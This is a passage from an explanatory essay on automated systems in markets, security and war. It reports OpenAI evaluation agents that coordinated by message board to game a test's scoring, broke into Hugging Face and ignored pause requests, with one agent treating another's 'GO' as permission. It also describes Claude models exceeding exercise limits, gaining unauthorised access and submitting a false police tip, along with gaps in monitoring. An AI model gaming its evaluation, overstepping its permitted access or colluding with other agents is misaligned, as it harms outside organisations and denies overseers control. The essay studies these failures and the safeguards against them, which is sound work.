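Breeden warned that agents responding in the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. The Bank also examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information in its November assessment, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Different models may provide less variety than their number suggests. Wang and Saxena cite a study of ten AI forecasters in a prediction market whose combined forecasts were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters has the same correlation, ρ, between its errors, then n of them are worth:

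n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ten forecasters are equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones, the correlation between them must be about 0.68. At that correlation, even a million forecasters would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Wang and Saxena also cite a simulation by Ross and colleagues in which language-model traders mispriced an asset together after reading the same misleading commentary. More capable models acted more alike, so better AI could increase herding.

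Other experiments found more variety. Thirty identical copies of R1 disagreed about whether to leave the fund. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language-model traders formed different expectations about future prices and traded more when they disagreed more. Like people, they tended to expect recent price rises to continue, and changing their instructions changed the size of the bubbles. By contrast, Thomas Henning and colleagues found in 2025 that language models in a similar experiment mostly traded near the asset's underlying value. They produced smaller bubbles than human traders did, but their strategies varied less.

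Agents seem to disagree most when the evidence leaves room for different conclusions. At θ = 0.55, the copies of R1 could reasonably expect either a calm market or a run. A headline about fraud at a company is a much clearer reason to sell, and three models from three suppliers all sold. Variety among models is therefore least reliable as a safeguard in the kind of event that regulators fear most. When all the models sell quickly, the price moves closer to what the company is worth if the headline is true, but further from it if the headline is false.

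The same abilities could make markets steadier. Investors who were too slow to buy in 2010 could now use an agent that checks for bad news within a minute and already has permission to buy. If it found no reason for the fall, it could buy while most people were still checking. Henning's results suggest that language models estimate value reasonably well when told what an asset pays. But to steady a market, an agent would have to check its sources, have money available and keep buying after prices had fallen a long way. A risk limit like a conventional market maker's would often stop it from buying at that point.

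Breeden said the Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. They are also considering market-wide kill switches. Asking which design features lead to herding seems more useful than asking whether AI in general is stabilising, because results so far have differed mainly between experiments that used different agents, instructions or information.

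### When the first offer wins

Agents can also create a race where none is needed. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, simulated a market in which some AI agents bought on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of businesses. For everyday tasks such as ordering a meal or finding somebody to do home repairs, the buying agents searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared offers and paid.

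The best models made close to the best possible purchases, but only when the search tool gave them an ideal list of businesses. They did much worse in larger markets. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first offer it received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers.

If the first of two competing offers were ten times as likely to be chosen as the second, it would win about 91% of the time. If it were thirty times as likely, it would win about 97% of the time. A restaurant would then gain more from answering a second sooner than from improving its food. Its rivals would have to speed up too, and customers would get faster replies without getting better meals.

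Unlike a market maker in London, the customer's agent has no reason to hurry, because a restaurant's offer will normally still be available half a minute later. The fastest seller benefits because the agent chooses hastily. The agent's owner could tell it to wait 30 seconds, put the offers in random order and compare them all, which would barely delay dinner.

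## When does a machine that never stops serve its controller?

An agent that orders dinner can wait half a minute, and many other machines don't need to react quickly either. They may still be worth having because they run continuously. The main danger of running continuously is that a mistake can go on until someone notices it.

Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even before holidays and illness. Eight-hour shifts also mean 21 handovers a week, and at each one the person leaving has to remember to report anything unusual. A machine can keep watch without shifts, and if one copy can't handle all the work, its controller can start a hundred more.

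A machine that never stops is most useful when events can happen at any hour and delay is harmful. Crypto markets never close, so a trader who has borrowed money has good reason to leave a program monitoring them overnight. Running a program that drafts letters at 3 a.m. brings little benefit if nobody will read them before nine.

The drawback of running many copies of a program is that they usually share the same flaw, so they are less likely to catch each other's mistakes than a hundred clerks, who make different ones.

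### Error rate times detection time

A faulty program tends to repeat its mistake until somebody notices. If it makes n decisions an hour and gets a fraction e of them wrong, each mistake costs c, and the fault lasts T hours, then:

loss = n × e × c × T

Suppose an insurer's program settles 100 small claims an hour. At 6 p.m. on Friday, a bad update makes it overpay 2% of claims by £200 each, which costs £400 an hour. The table shows the total loss by the time somebody notices, and the loss if the error rate were a tenth as high.

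| | Noticed after an hour | Noticed on Saturday at 9 a.m. | Noticed on Monday at 9 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2% of claims wrong** | £400 | £6,000 | £25,200 |
| **0.2% of claims wrong** | £40 | £600 | £2,520 |

Suppose running the program over the weekend saves £1 a claim, or £6,300 in all. At the higher error rate, with nobody checking until Monday, the insurer saves money overall if the program goes wrong on fewer than one weekend in four. If an alarm let staff find and fix the fault within an hour, the insurer would save money even if the program went wrong every weekend.

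Making the program more accurate can help less than you would expect from the table, because rare mistakes take longer to find. Say a supervisor checks one claim in 100, picked at random, and recognises any mistake. By the time a mistake turns up in the sample, the program will have made 100 on average, at a cost of £20,000. Finding one takes about 50 hours at an error rate of 2% and about 500 hours at 0.2%, but the average cost per fault is the same. To reduce that cost, the supervisor has to check more claims or get better at guessing which ones to check.

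A very high rate of mistakes can also make up for a short detection time, as when Knight Capital ruined itself in 45 minutes.

### A long weekend at Hugging Face

In computer security, attackers and defenders can both run machines all night. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and spread through several of its internal systems over a weekend without OpenAI's knowledge.

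The agents took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. They averaged one action every 22 seconds. A person could keep up that pace for a while, but would need about two weeks of eight-hour days to do as much, and the defenders could have used the nights to catch up. The agents' stamina and numbers probably mattered more than their reaction time.

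The defenders used AI too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to sort real warnings from the daily noise. The company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

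One intrusion can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI overall, and the answer probably depends on the stage of finding and fixing a flaw. A software company that finds a flaw in its own code first can prepare a fix in private, so faster searching helps defenders. Once the fix is public, attackers know there is a flaw to look for, and users have to install the fix before they are attacked.

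Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to build a working attack after a fix came out, while a typical organisation took 20 days to install the fix. With AI, the attackers need only three days. The organisation also speeds up, but it still has to test the fix and schedule restarts, so it takes ten days. It is now twice as fast but exposed for a week, whereas previously it wasn't exposed at all. Attackers can also target whichever organisation is slowest.

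### Repairs in a hurry

Faster repairs also cause problems. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a run of failures in November. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and the rush to fix them caused some limited outages and delays. Then a security start-up used AI to help find a flaw in Java, another widely used language. On November 17, American authorities urged organisations to install the fix.

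On the same day, the National Security Agency lost an internal network that carries classified messages. The agency said this happened during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in a television interview that some systems did "not come back up" after the patching that followed the PHP alert.

The other failures that month had a weaker connection to AI, or none. Microsoft's email and office services went down on November 11, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix the company had begun installing in the summer. Microsoft said AI was not the cause. Two days later, a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the country for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments, and Apple blamed an internal update for problems with its app store. The government and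 the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

Faster attacks might lead organisations to accept more outages of the NSA's kind. Suppose a successful attack would cost an organisation £10 million and an outage would cost £500,000. Installing a fix immediately carries a 5% chance of an outage. A day of testing cuts that to 1%, which saves £20,000 on average. If the chance of an attack during that day is 0.1%, waiting costs £10,000 on average, so the organisation should test first. If faster attackers raise the chance to 1%, waiting costs £100,000, and it should install the fix at once. Outages can then become more common even in months when nobody attacks. A day of testing would not have caught Microsoft's defect, however, which took months to cause trouble.

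### What OpenAI wanted, and what its agents did

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, to decide what safeguards they needed before release. It did not intend to attack anyone. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks given to the agents, and some of those may have no solution. A person with an impossible task eventually complains or stops, but these agents rarely gave up. On July 8, one of them left a request for help where others could read it.

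METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim appears to have been to find out how the test was scored.

Within hours, the agents had found a shortcut to the correct answers. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended method, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. They broke into another company's systems, which added nothing to their scores because OpenAI's version of the program did not check their method.

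A machine that never stops helps its controller as long as the task can be done. If the task is impossible, each extra hour costs money and gives the machine another chance to cause harm.

OpenAI took a long time to notice. Agents had first left messages for one another during training on May 12, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. On July 4, heavy traffic from agents brought down an internal service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, but those in charge of the repair didn't know what the messages meant. The tests resumed, and the agents soon set up a new message board.

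By July 10, OpenAI's agents were trying to get into Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day of the announcement to ask about the attack. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, and the next day OpenAI realised that its agents were the intruders. By then, ten days had passed since the first attempts on Hugging Face and 69 since the first message.

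OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI has improved the software with hindsight.

When the most serious alerts go off, staff must now pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the average pace of the July intrusion, the agents would take about 80 actions in that time.

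### One agent's mistakes and the behaviour of a group

The formula for losses assumes that mistakes add up, which is reasonable for agents that work separately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives an example from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In 9 of 43 runs, the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits of a hacking exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. This 21% error rate is very high but fairly predictable, so ten times as many runs would probably produce about 90 such cases.

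METR found that the agents in the OpenAI incident together reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test but gave the others useful information. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of them.

Goals spread in the same way. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because it reasoned that this would exceed its instructions. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from copying private data. But METR counted 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, and more than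 90% of them soon joined in.

Traders can herd without communicating, but OpenAI's agents communicated to divide the work and changed one another's aims. Testing each agent separately, with no way to communicate, would have shown how persistent it was but not what the agents would do together.

The group's members duplicated work, ignored requests to pause and got in one another's way. They never found the general method of cheating they were looking for, and METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped them.

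Large groups of agents are also harder to supervise. A person reading one message every ten seconds, without sleeping, would have needed eight days to read what the agents wrote in five. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, warns that the people overseeing such systems can be overwhelmed before they can intervene. It also warns of failures between agents from different organisations, which no single organisation can control.

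OpenAI ran all the agents and could stop them by itself once it knew what they were doing, so this was not quite a runaway interaction. If the agents had belonged to ten companies, each company could have switched off only its own.

### A false tip to the police

Small mistakes can take even longer to find. On July 18, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case (Associated Press, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

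*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what Claude had done. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after Claude sent the tip. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no detective had received it. If Claude had sent one such tip a day, it would have sent about 80 before anyone told the police.

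Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several kinds of unintended behaviour on real websites, some run by American government agencies. For instance, Claude submitted sensitive forms and obtained data that required payment or permission. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects. It attributes most of them to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task as given. OpenAI's agents had a similar tendency, but Anthropic's report does not describe agents organising one another.

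When a model sends one false form, nothing breaks, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate. Even when the OpenAI agents crashed a service, their controller missed the significance of the crash.

Anthropic had similar trouble finding an older and more serious case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had intended the exercises to be simulated and had told Claude it had no internet access, but somebody had set them up incorrectly and the access was real. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence.

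Anthropic found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests. The fourth happened in January, but the search missed those records and the case was not discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. A person reviewing one record a minute, day and night, would need more than 17 years to get through those. The scan found no other cases as serious, though it relied on a Claude model to recognise misbehaviour by Claude.

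Searching old records can't prevent the first mistake, or any that follow before somebody looks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time check. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It detects the behaviour it recognises almost immediately. Misuse of a form on an ordinary website is harder to catch this way, because most forms are harmless and the user may want the model to fill them in.

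Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that, after the October findings, Anthropic took the simpler step of cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites during the tests but makes it harder to find out how Claude will behave on live sites once customers use it.

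## Could automated forces escalate a conflict that neither side wanted?

OpenAI could stop its agents because it ran all of them. If the automated systems of two hostile navies began reacting to each other, each navy could switch off only its own, and the first to do so might lose its ships. The result could be a flash war, which starts before anybody has decided to fight. No flash war is known to have happened, so the evidence comes from false alarms, wargames and simulations.

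### The fear of being second

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He asked whether a temptation to strike first, too small to start a war by itself, could grow as each side worked out what the other must be thinking.

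Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. The table gives an example with invented losses for two states.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A loses 0, B loses 0 | A loses 100, B loses 40 |
| **A strikes** | A loses 40, B loses 100 | A loses 80, B loses 80 |

If A is sure that B will wait, A should wait too. If A is sure that B will strike, A should strike as well and lose 80 instead of 100. If A is unsure, its best choice depends on p, the probability that B will strike. On average, A loses 100p by waiting and 40(1 − p) + 80p by striking. It loses less by striking only if p is above two-thirds, so A should still wait if it thinks there is a 60% chance that B will strike.

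New weapons can change this. Suppose fast drones could destroy most of a rival's forces in a surprise attack, so that a state that strikes alone loses only 10. A should then strike if p is above one-third. Suppose instead that both states have nuclear submarines that would survive any attack. A state that strikes alone then loses 90, and if both strike, each loses 95. A should then wait unless it is about 95% sure that B will strike, and a false alarm is much less likely to start a war.

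### From two gunmen to two swarms

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) apply similar reasoning to swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their own movements. They imagine a crisis in which two countries have deployed armed swarms close to each other. Cheap drones that attack from many directions at once are hard to stop, so each side has an incentive to fire first. A swarm that waits for a person's approval may not survive, so each side lets its software respond within a fraction of a second. Then one system mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame and fires.

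The outcome depends on how the two programs react to each other. Suppose B's swarm fires one shot by mistake. A's drones fire two shots for every one they detect, and B's fire one, so the volleys double with each exchange. If each reply takes half a second, they grow to about a thousand shots in ten seconds, provided the drones have enough ammunition. If B's drones fired only 0.4 shots on average for each one they detected, the volleys would shrink by a fifth with each exchange and soon stop.

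As with the booksellers discussed earlier, the feedback gain is the product of the two sides' settings. Neither side can find it by testing its own swarm, because the other keeps its software secret. Altmann and Sauer accept that this kind of escalation requires automation on both sides. If only one side has a swarm, there is no chain of machine reactions to set off.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its autonomous-weapons policy, popularised the comparison with the 2010 Flash Crash in *Army of None* (2018). Competition may push armed forces to adopt autonomous weapons even if they would rather not. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then America's deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for things that happen faster than humans can react. But he added that it might face a competitor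 "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are".

Speed can also cause trouble when it works as Boyd intended and paralyses the enemy's headquarters. Burgess Laird points out, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), that doing this to Iraq or Serbia is very different from doing it to a nuclear power. A government that has lost track of events can't easily negotiate and may fear that its nuclear weapons are about to be destroyed.

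Laird describes a Baltic war in which NATO swarms attack Russian radars and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO might see this as an ordinary step towards driving out an invasion force. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow might think an attack on its nuclear deterrent had begun and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons while it still could. Laird also worries that if one side slowed its attacks to signal that it wanted to talk, the other's software might treat this as a chance to attack harder.

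Such escalation does not necessarily require autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018) wrote a fictional history of a flash war between the United States and China that ends in a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the more mundane danger that commanders under pressure will choose from a list of options generated by an algorithm without considering others.

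### Five missiles that weren't there

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the alert was at the system's highest confidence level. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack, but he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles. Petrov later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

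The system's confidence level reflected how much the light looked like a launch, but didn't account for how unlikely an attack was. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any night was one in a million, and the satellites produced a convincing false alarm one night in a thousand. Even if the satellites never missed an attack, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

The Irregular Warfare Center says that Soviet retaliation would have been "almost certain" if Petrov had followed the rules. That seems too strong, because his report would have gone to senior officers who could also have asked about the radars. Altmann and Sauer note that both superpowers had several false alarms and that people caught the mistake each time. They had time to check because ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and bombers take hours. A drone swarm a kilometre away would leave only seconds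 to check.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to make sure that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Accounts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) explains that, in most accounts, the system would try to contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would give local commanders the authority to launch and fire rockets that transmitted the order.

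Perimeter may have reduced the risk that Soviet leaders would start a war by mistake. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed people who had worked on it, reported in 2009 that it was partly meant to restrain those leaders. A leader who believed that retaliation would follow even after his death had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This benefit had to be weighed against the risk that Perimeter itself would fail and start a war.

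### Wargames with human players

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the game, China, the United States and America's allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. RAND concluded that the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation.

A move-by-move account of the game from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute, gives more weight to other causes. When Japan and the United States held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, China only watched. China then followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare, sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. In response,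 Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

In this account, the conflict escalated because the players misread each other, not because anyone lost control in a matter of seconds. Attacks on machines seemed to carry little risk until they led to an attack on people. RAND thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and most of the forces in danger were machines, and most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in danger. Japan and the United States roughly followed the first, more cautious arrangement, but it put them at a disadvantage because it left China with the initiative.

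*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a game about Taiwan that the Hoover Institution at Stanford ran in autumn 2025, with people playing Chinese leaders. In the game, an AI-enabled system malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel, killing some of those on board. American politicians called for revenge, the US Navy began patrolling with Taiwan's, and the United States and China came to the brink of war. The malfunction was scripted, so the game can't show how likely one is. But it is a plausible example of how a machine's momentary error could cause a crisis among people that lasts for days.

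CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a 2023 experiment that found less cause for alarm. The researchers put 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience through a crisis with a fictional nuclear power. They gave one randomly assigned group information about how much AI the rival used and left the other uncertain. In the first round, the groups' responses showed no statistically significant difference, and most players combined diplomacy with other measures instead of relying on force.

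This experiment was too small to rule out an important effect. Suppose uncertainty about the rival's AI raised the share of players choosing a particular military option from 40% to 60%. With about 15 players in each group, a standard statistical test would miss that difference roughly four times in five. The experiment also varied only what players knew about a rival's AI, and they never had to deal with automated forces shooting at each other.

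### Language models with nuclear weapons

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of the same AI model lead eight fictional countries for two simulated weeks. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are now very old, and one had not received the usual training to follow instructions safely.

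*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used more recent models, though newer ones have since replaced them too. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's move before choosing its own.

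At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the other's homeland. Models often reduced their level of force, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, such as a threat or strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

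The outcome depended heavily on which models were playing. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. In another, a game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. As with drone swarms, testing a model against one opponent may reveal little about how it will behave against another.

### Did deadlines change the choices?

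Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline and nine were open-ended. GPT-5.2 changed most between the two formats. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, usually because it held back while they escalated, but won six of its eight games with a deadline. The highest level of escalation it typically reached was nuclear posturing in open-ended games, and somewhere between a threat of strategic attack and a final warning in games with a deadline. Claude's highest level hardly changed, but it won all six of its open-ended games and only two of its six with a deadline.

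The scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. A game about a regime's survival might lead to more escalation than one about an alliance, whatever the time limit. Payne acknowledges this, but considers deadlines the better explanation because each model behaved fairly consistently across scenarios.

Deadlines in these games were also set in turns, so the models knew when the game would end but had no less time to think. A player who is losing on the last turn has no later turns to worry about. Accepting defeat means certain failure, while a nuclear threat might work. People often gamble at the end of a game for the same reason. The results therefore suggest that it is risky to tell a model its last chance is approaching, but they don't show what happens when two machines have only milliseconds to react.

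In a simulation, GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war without choosing it. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one, to represent a technical fault or a disobeyed order, and told only the side responsible that it was an accident. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced in this way. At 10%, a side that takes ten such actions has about a 65% chance of at least one accident, so staying at a high level of alert can be dangerous even for a side that doesn't plan to escalate further.

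### What the games leave out

The rules of Payne's simulation penalized restraint. Whichever side chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. Aggression sometimes succeeds in real wars too, but a leader who makes a concession may gain a ceasefire, keep an ally or save a city.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games teach us about language models and very little about human leaders. They suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. Classic books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, but much less has been written about how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war after it has begun. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and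 the training data doesn't include their more doubtful private conversations. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different books.

Other simulations had less alarming results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of runs in which a model received military doctrine and historical cases and had to explicitly weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and stalemates were more common than decisive victories. The two sets of results are hard to compare because Keay gives no figures, but they suggest that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions.

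Human players have limitations too, because they know that nobody will die and may try something bold just to see what happens. No number of games can establish how often a real crisis would turn into a war. More importantly for the flash-war argument, none of these exercises connected two countries' real weapons software and ran it at full speed.

### Three reasons for doubt

Software may react in a microsecond, but ships and missiles still have to travel. A warship moving at 30 knots takes nearly two hours to cover 100 kilometres, and a typical cruise missile takes over an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres. A flash war is therefore most plausible where forces are already close together, or in cyberattacks and radio jamming. Even then, the fighting may stop by itself. Two swarms of 200 drones could destroy each other over a strait in a minute, but somebody would then have to decide whether to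 send more.

Leaders can also choose not to respond. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in retaliation, then called them off, saying they would have killed about 150 people and been disproportionate. Calling them off would probably have been harder if the aircraft had carried a crew. Automated forces might therefore make restraint easier, although RAND's game suggests that rivals may also attack unmanned craft more readily.

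Finally, automation can give people more time to think. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need ten minutes to assess the warning, and the order to respond must go out five minutes before impact. The leader has 15 minutes to decide. If a machine cuts the assessment to two minutes, the leader has 23. Horowitz thinks the extra time could reduce the pressure to decide hastily. But it could disappear if rivals build faster missiles or commanders use the saved minutes to prepare an earlier launch.

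These replies make a full-scale war fought entirely by machines seem unlikely. They are less reassuring about a small automated clash that kills people, because the leaders responding to it may have little time, misleading information, and advice from the same automation that caused the clash.

### States that can afford to wait

Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, argues that a state's willingness to take risks with nuclear automation depends largely on how confident it is in its second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and allow it to retaliate. A confident government has little reason to let a machine launch early, but one that fears losing everything in the first few minutes may be drawn to a faster, less reliable system.

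He thinks this could explain why American officials have been unenthusiastic about automating nuclear decisions. In 2016, for example, the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 because "I like the man in the loop". Russia, which considers its conventional forces weaker than America's, has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo. Horowitz expects that vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted by automation. Autocrats may also favor it because they would depend less on officers who might disobey.

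The argument fits the payoff table, where secure submarines raised the threshold for striking first to about 95%. But a state's confidence in its submarines also depends on its rival's technology. Suppose a country has four submarines at sea, each with a 90% chance of surviving a surprise attack. If their fates are independent, the chance of losing all four is one in 10,000. If a rival uses AI to track submarines better and each one's chance of survival falls to 50%, the chance of losing all four rises to one in 16. Their fates may not be independent, since a method that finds one submarine could find the others.

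Horowitz doubts that AI will make such attacks easy. An attacker would have to find mobile missile launchers across a large country, send their positions to its own forces and hit them all before they moved. Tracking submarines would take many sensors, and radio signals travel badly through water. Still, doubt about whether its weapons are safe can be enough to make a government start taking risks.

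Horowitz also expects the danger to change over time, because people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and too little after it disappoints them, before experience corrects their view. An officer in Petrov's position could accept a false alarm out of too much trust, or, out of too little, ignore a good system that correctly identified the alarm as false. Horowitz admits that the evidence does not yet support even a weak empirical claim about AI's overall effect on nuclear stability, so his argument is best treated as a prediction about which states to watch.

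### How far does the comparison with markets go?

Flash crashes show that separate automated systems can produce a result none of their owners wanted. But wars and markets differ in how a disturbance spreads and what can stop it.

On an exchange, all orders go to the same computer, and everyone sees a falling price within moments. Armed forces have no such shared signal, so a clash between drones in the Baltic won't automatically set off drones in the Pacific. This makes a worldwide chain reaction less likely, but the protection will weaken if armies succeed in connecting all their sensors and weapons to one network. The lack of shared information also makes mistakes harder to correct, because each side sees only its own version of what happened.

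An exchange can pause trading for everyone, as Chicago's did with futures in 2010. Altmann and Sauer emphasise that no authority can do this to two armies. Governments can agree on rules beforehand, but during a fight each side has to trust the other to follow them.

Market losses are also easier to reverse than military losses such as a sunk ship, because an exchange can cancel trades. A fall in prices also attracts buyers who hope to profit, and their buying pushes prices back up. War has no equally dependable check on escalation. Fear of nuclear retaliation can restrain both sides, but under Schelling's conditions fear can also lead one of them to strike first.

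Escalation may be easier to stop in war than in markets in one respect, because fewer players are involved. Thousands of traders can take part in a crash, and one careful firm that stops trading may make it worse by removing a buyer. In a fight between two swarms, either side can bring the gain below one by changing its own setting, as B did in the earlier example by firing fewer shots. But B must be willing to lose some drones to a rival that may be attacking deliberately.

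War compares worst with markets in how much practice automated systems get against their rivals. Trading programs interact all day, and researchers have recorded thousands of small crashes. Armed forces rarely meet in combat, and in peacetime they hide their wartime software from one another. The Patriot air defense system shot down friendly aircraft even after years of exercises. Two hostile drone swarms would have had much less practice together, and each side would have good reason to mislead the other about how its drones would respond.

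## Which brakes work, and what do they cost?

An exchange can pause all its traders at once, but no one has that power over two navies. Regulators have also tried many of their brakes in real crashes, while several military brakes have never been put into practice. A brake can give people more time to intervene, reduce each machine's reaction so that the feedback gain stays below one, or remove the advantage of being faster.

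| What the brake changes | In markets | In war |
|---|---|---|
| **Time to intervene** | Price bands, market-wide halts, kill switches | Human approval, distance between forces, hotlines |
| **Size of each reaction** | Risk limits | Limits on place, time and target; restraint as the default |
| **Prize for speed** | Speed bumps, batch auctions | Forces that would survive a first strike |

### Pausing one share at a time

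After the 2010 Flash Crash, American regulators banned the placeholder bids at which Accenture's shares had sold for a cent. They also introduced price bands for individual securities, a form of circuit breaker, which is a rule that automatically halts or limits activity at a set threshold. Each band follows the average price over the previous five minutes, and for a large company's shares it usually extends 5% either way. Nobody can trade outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

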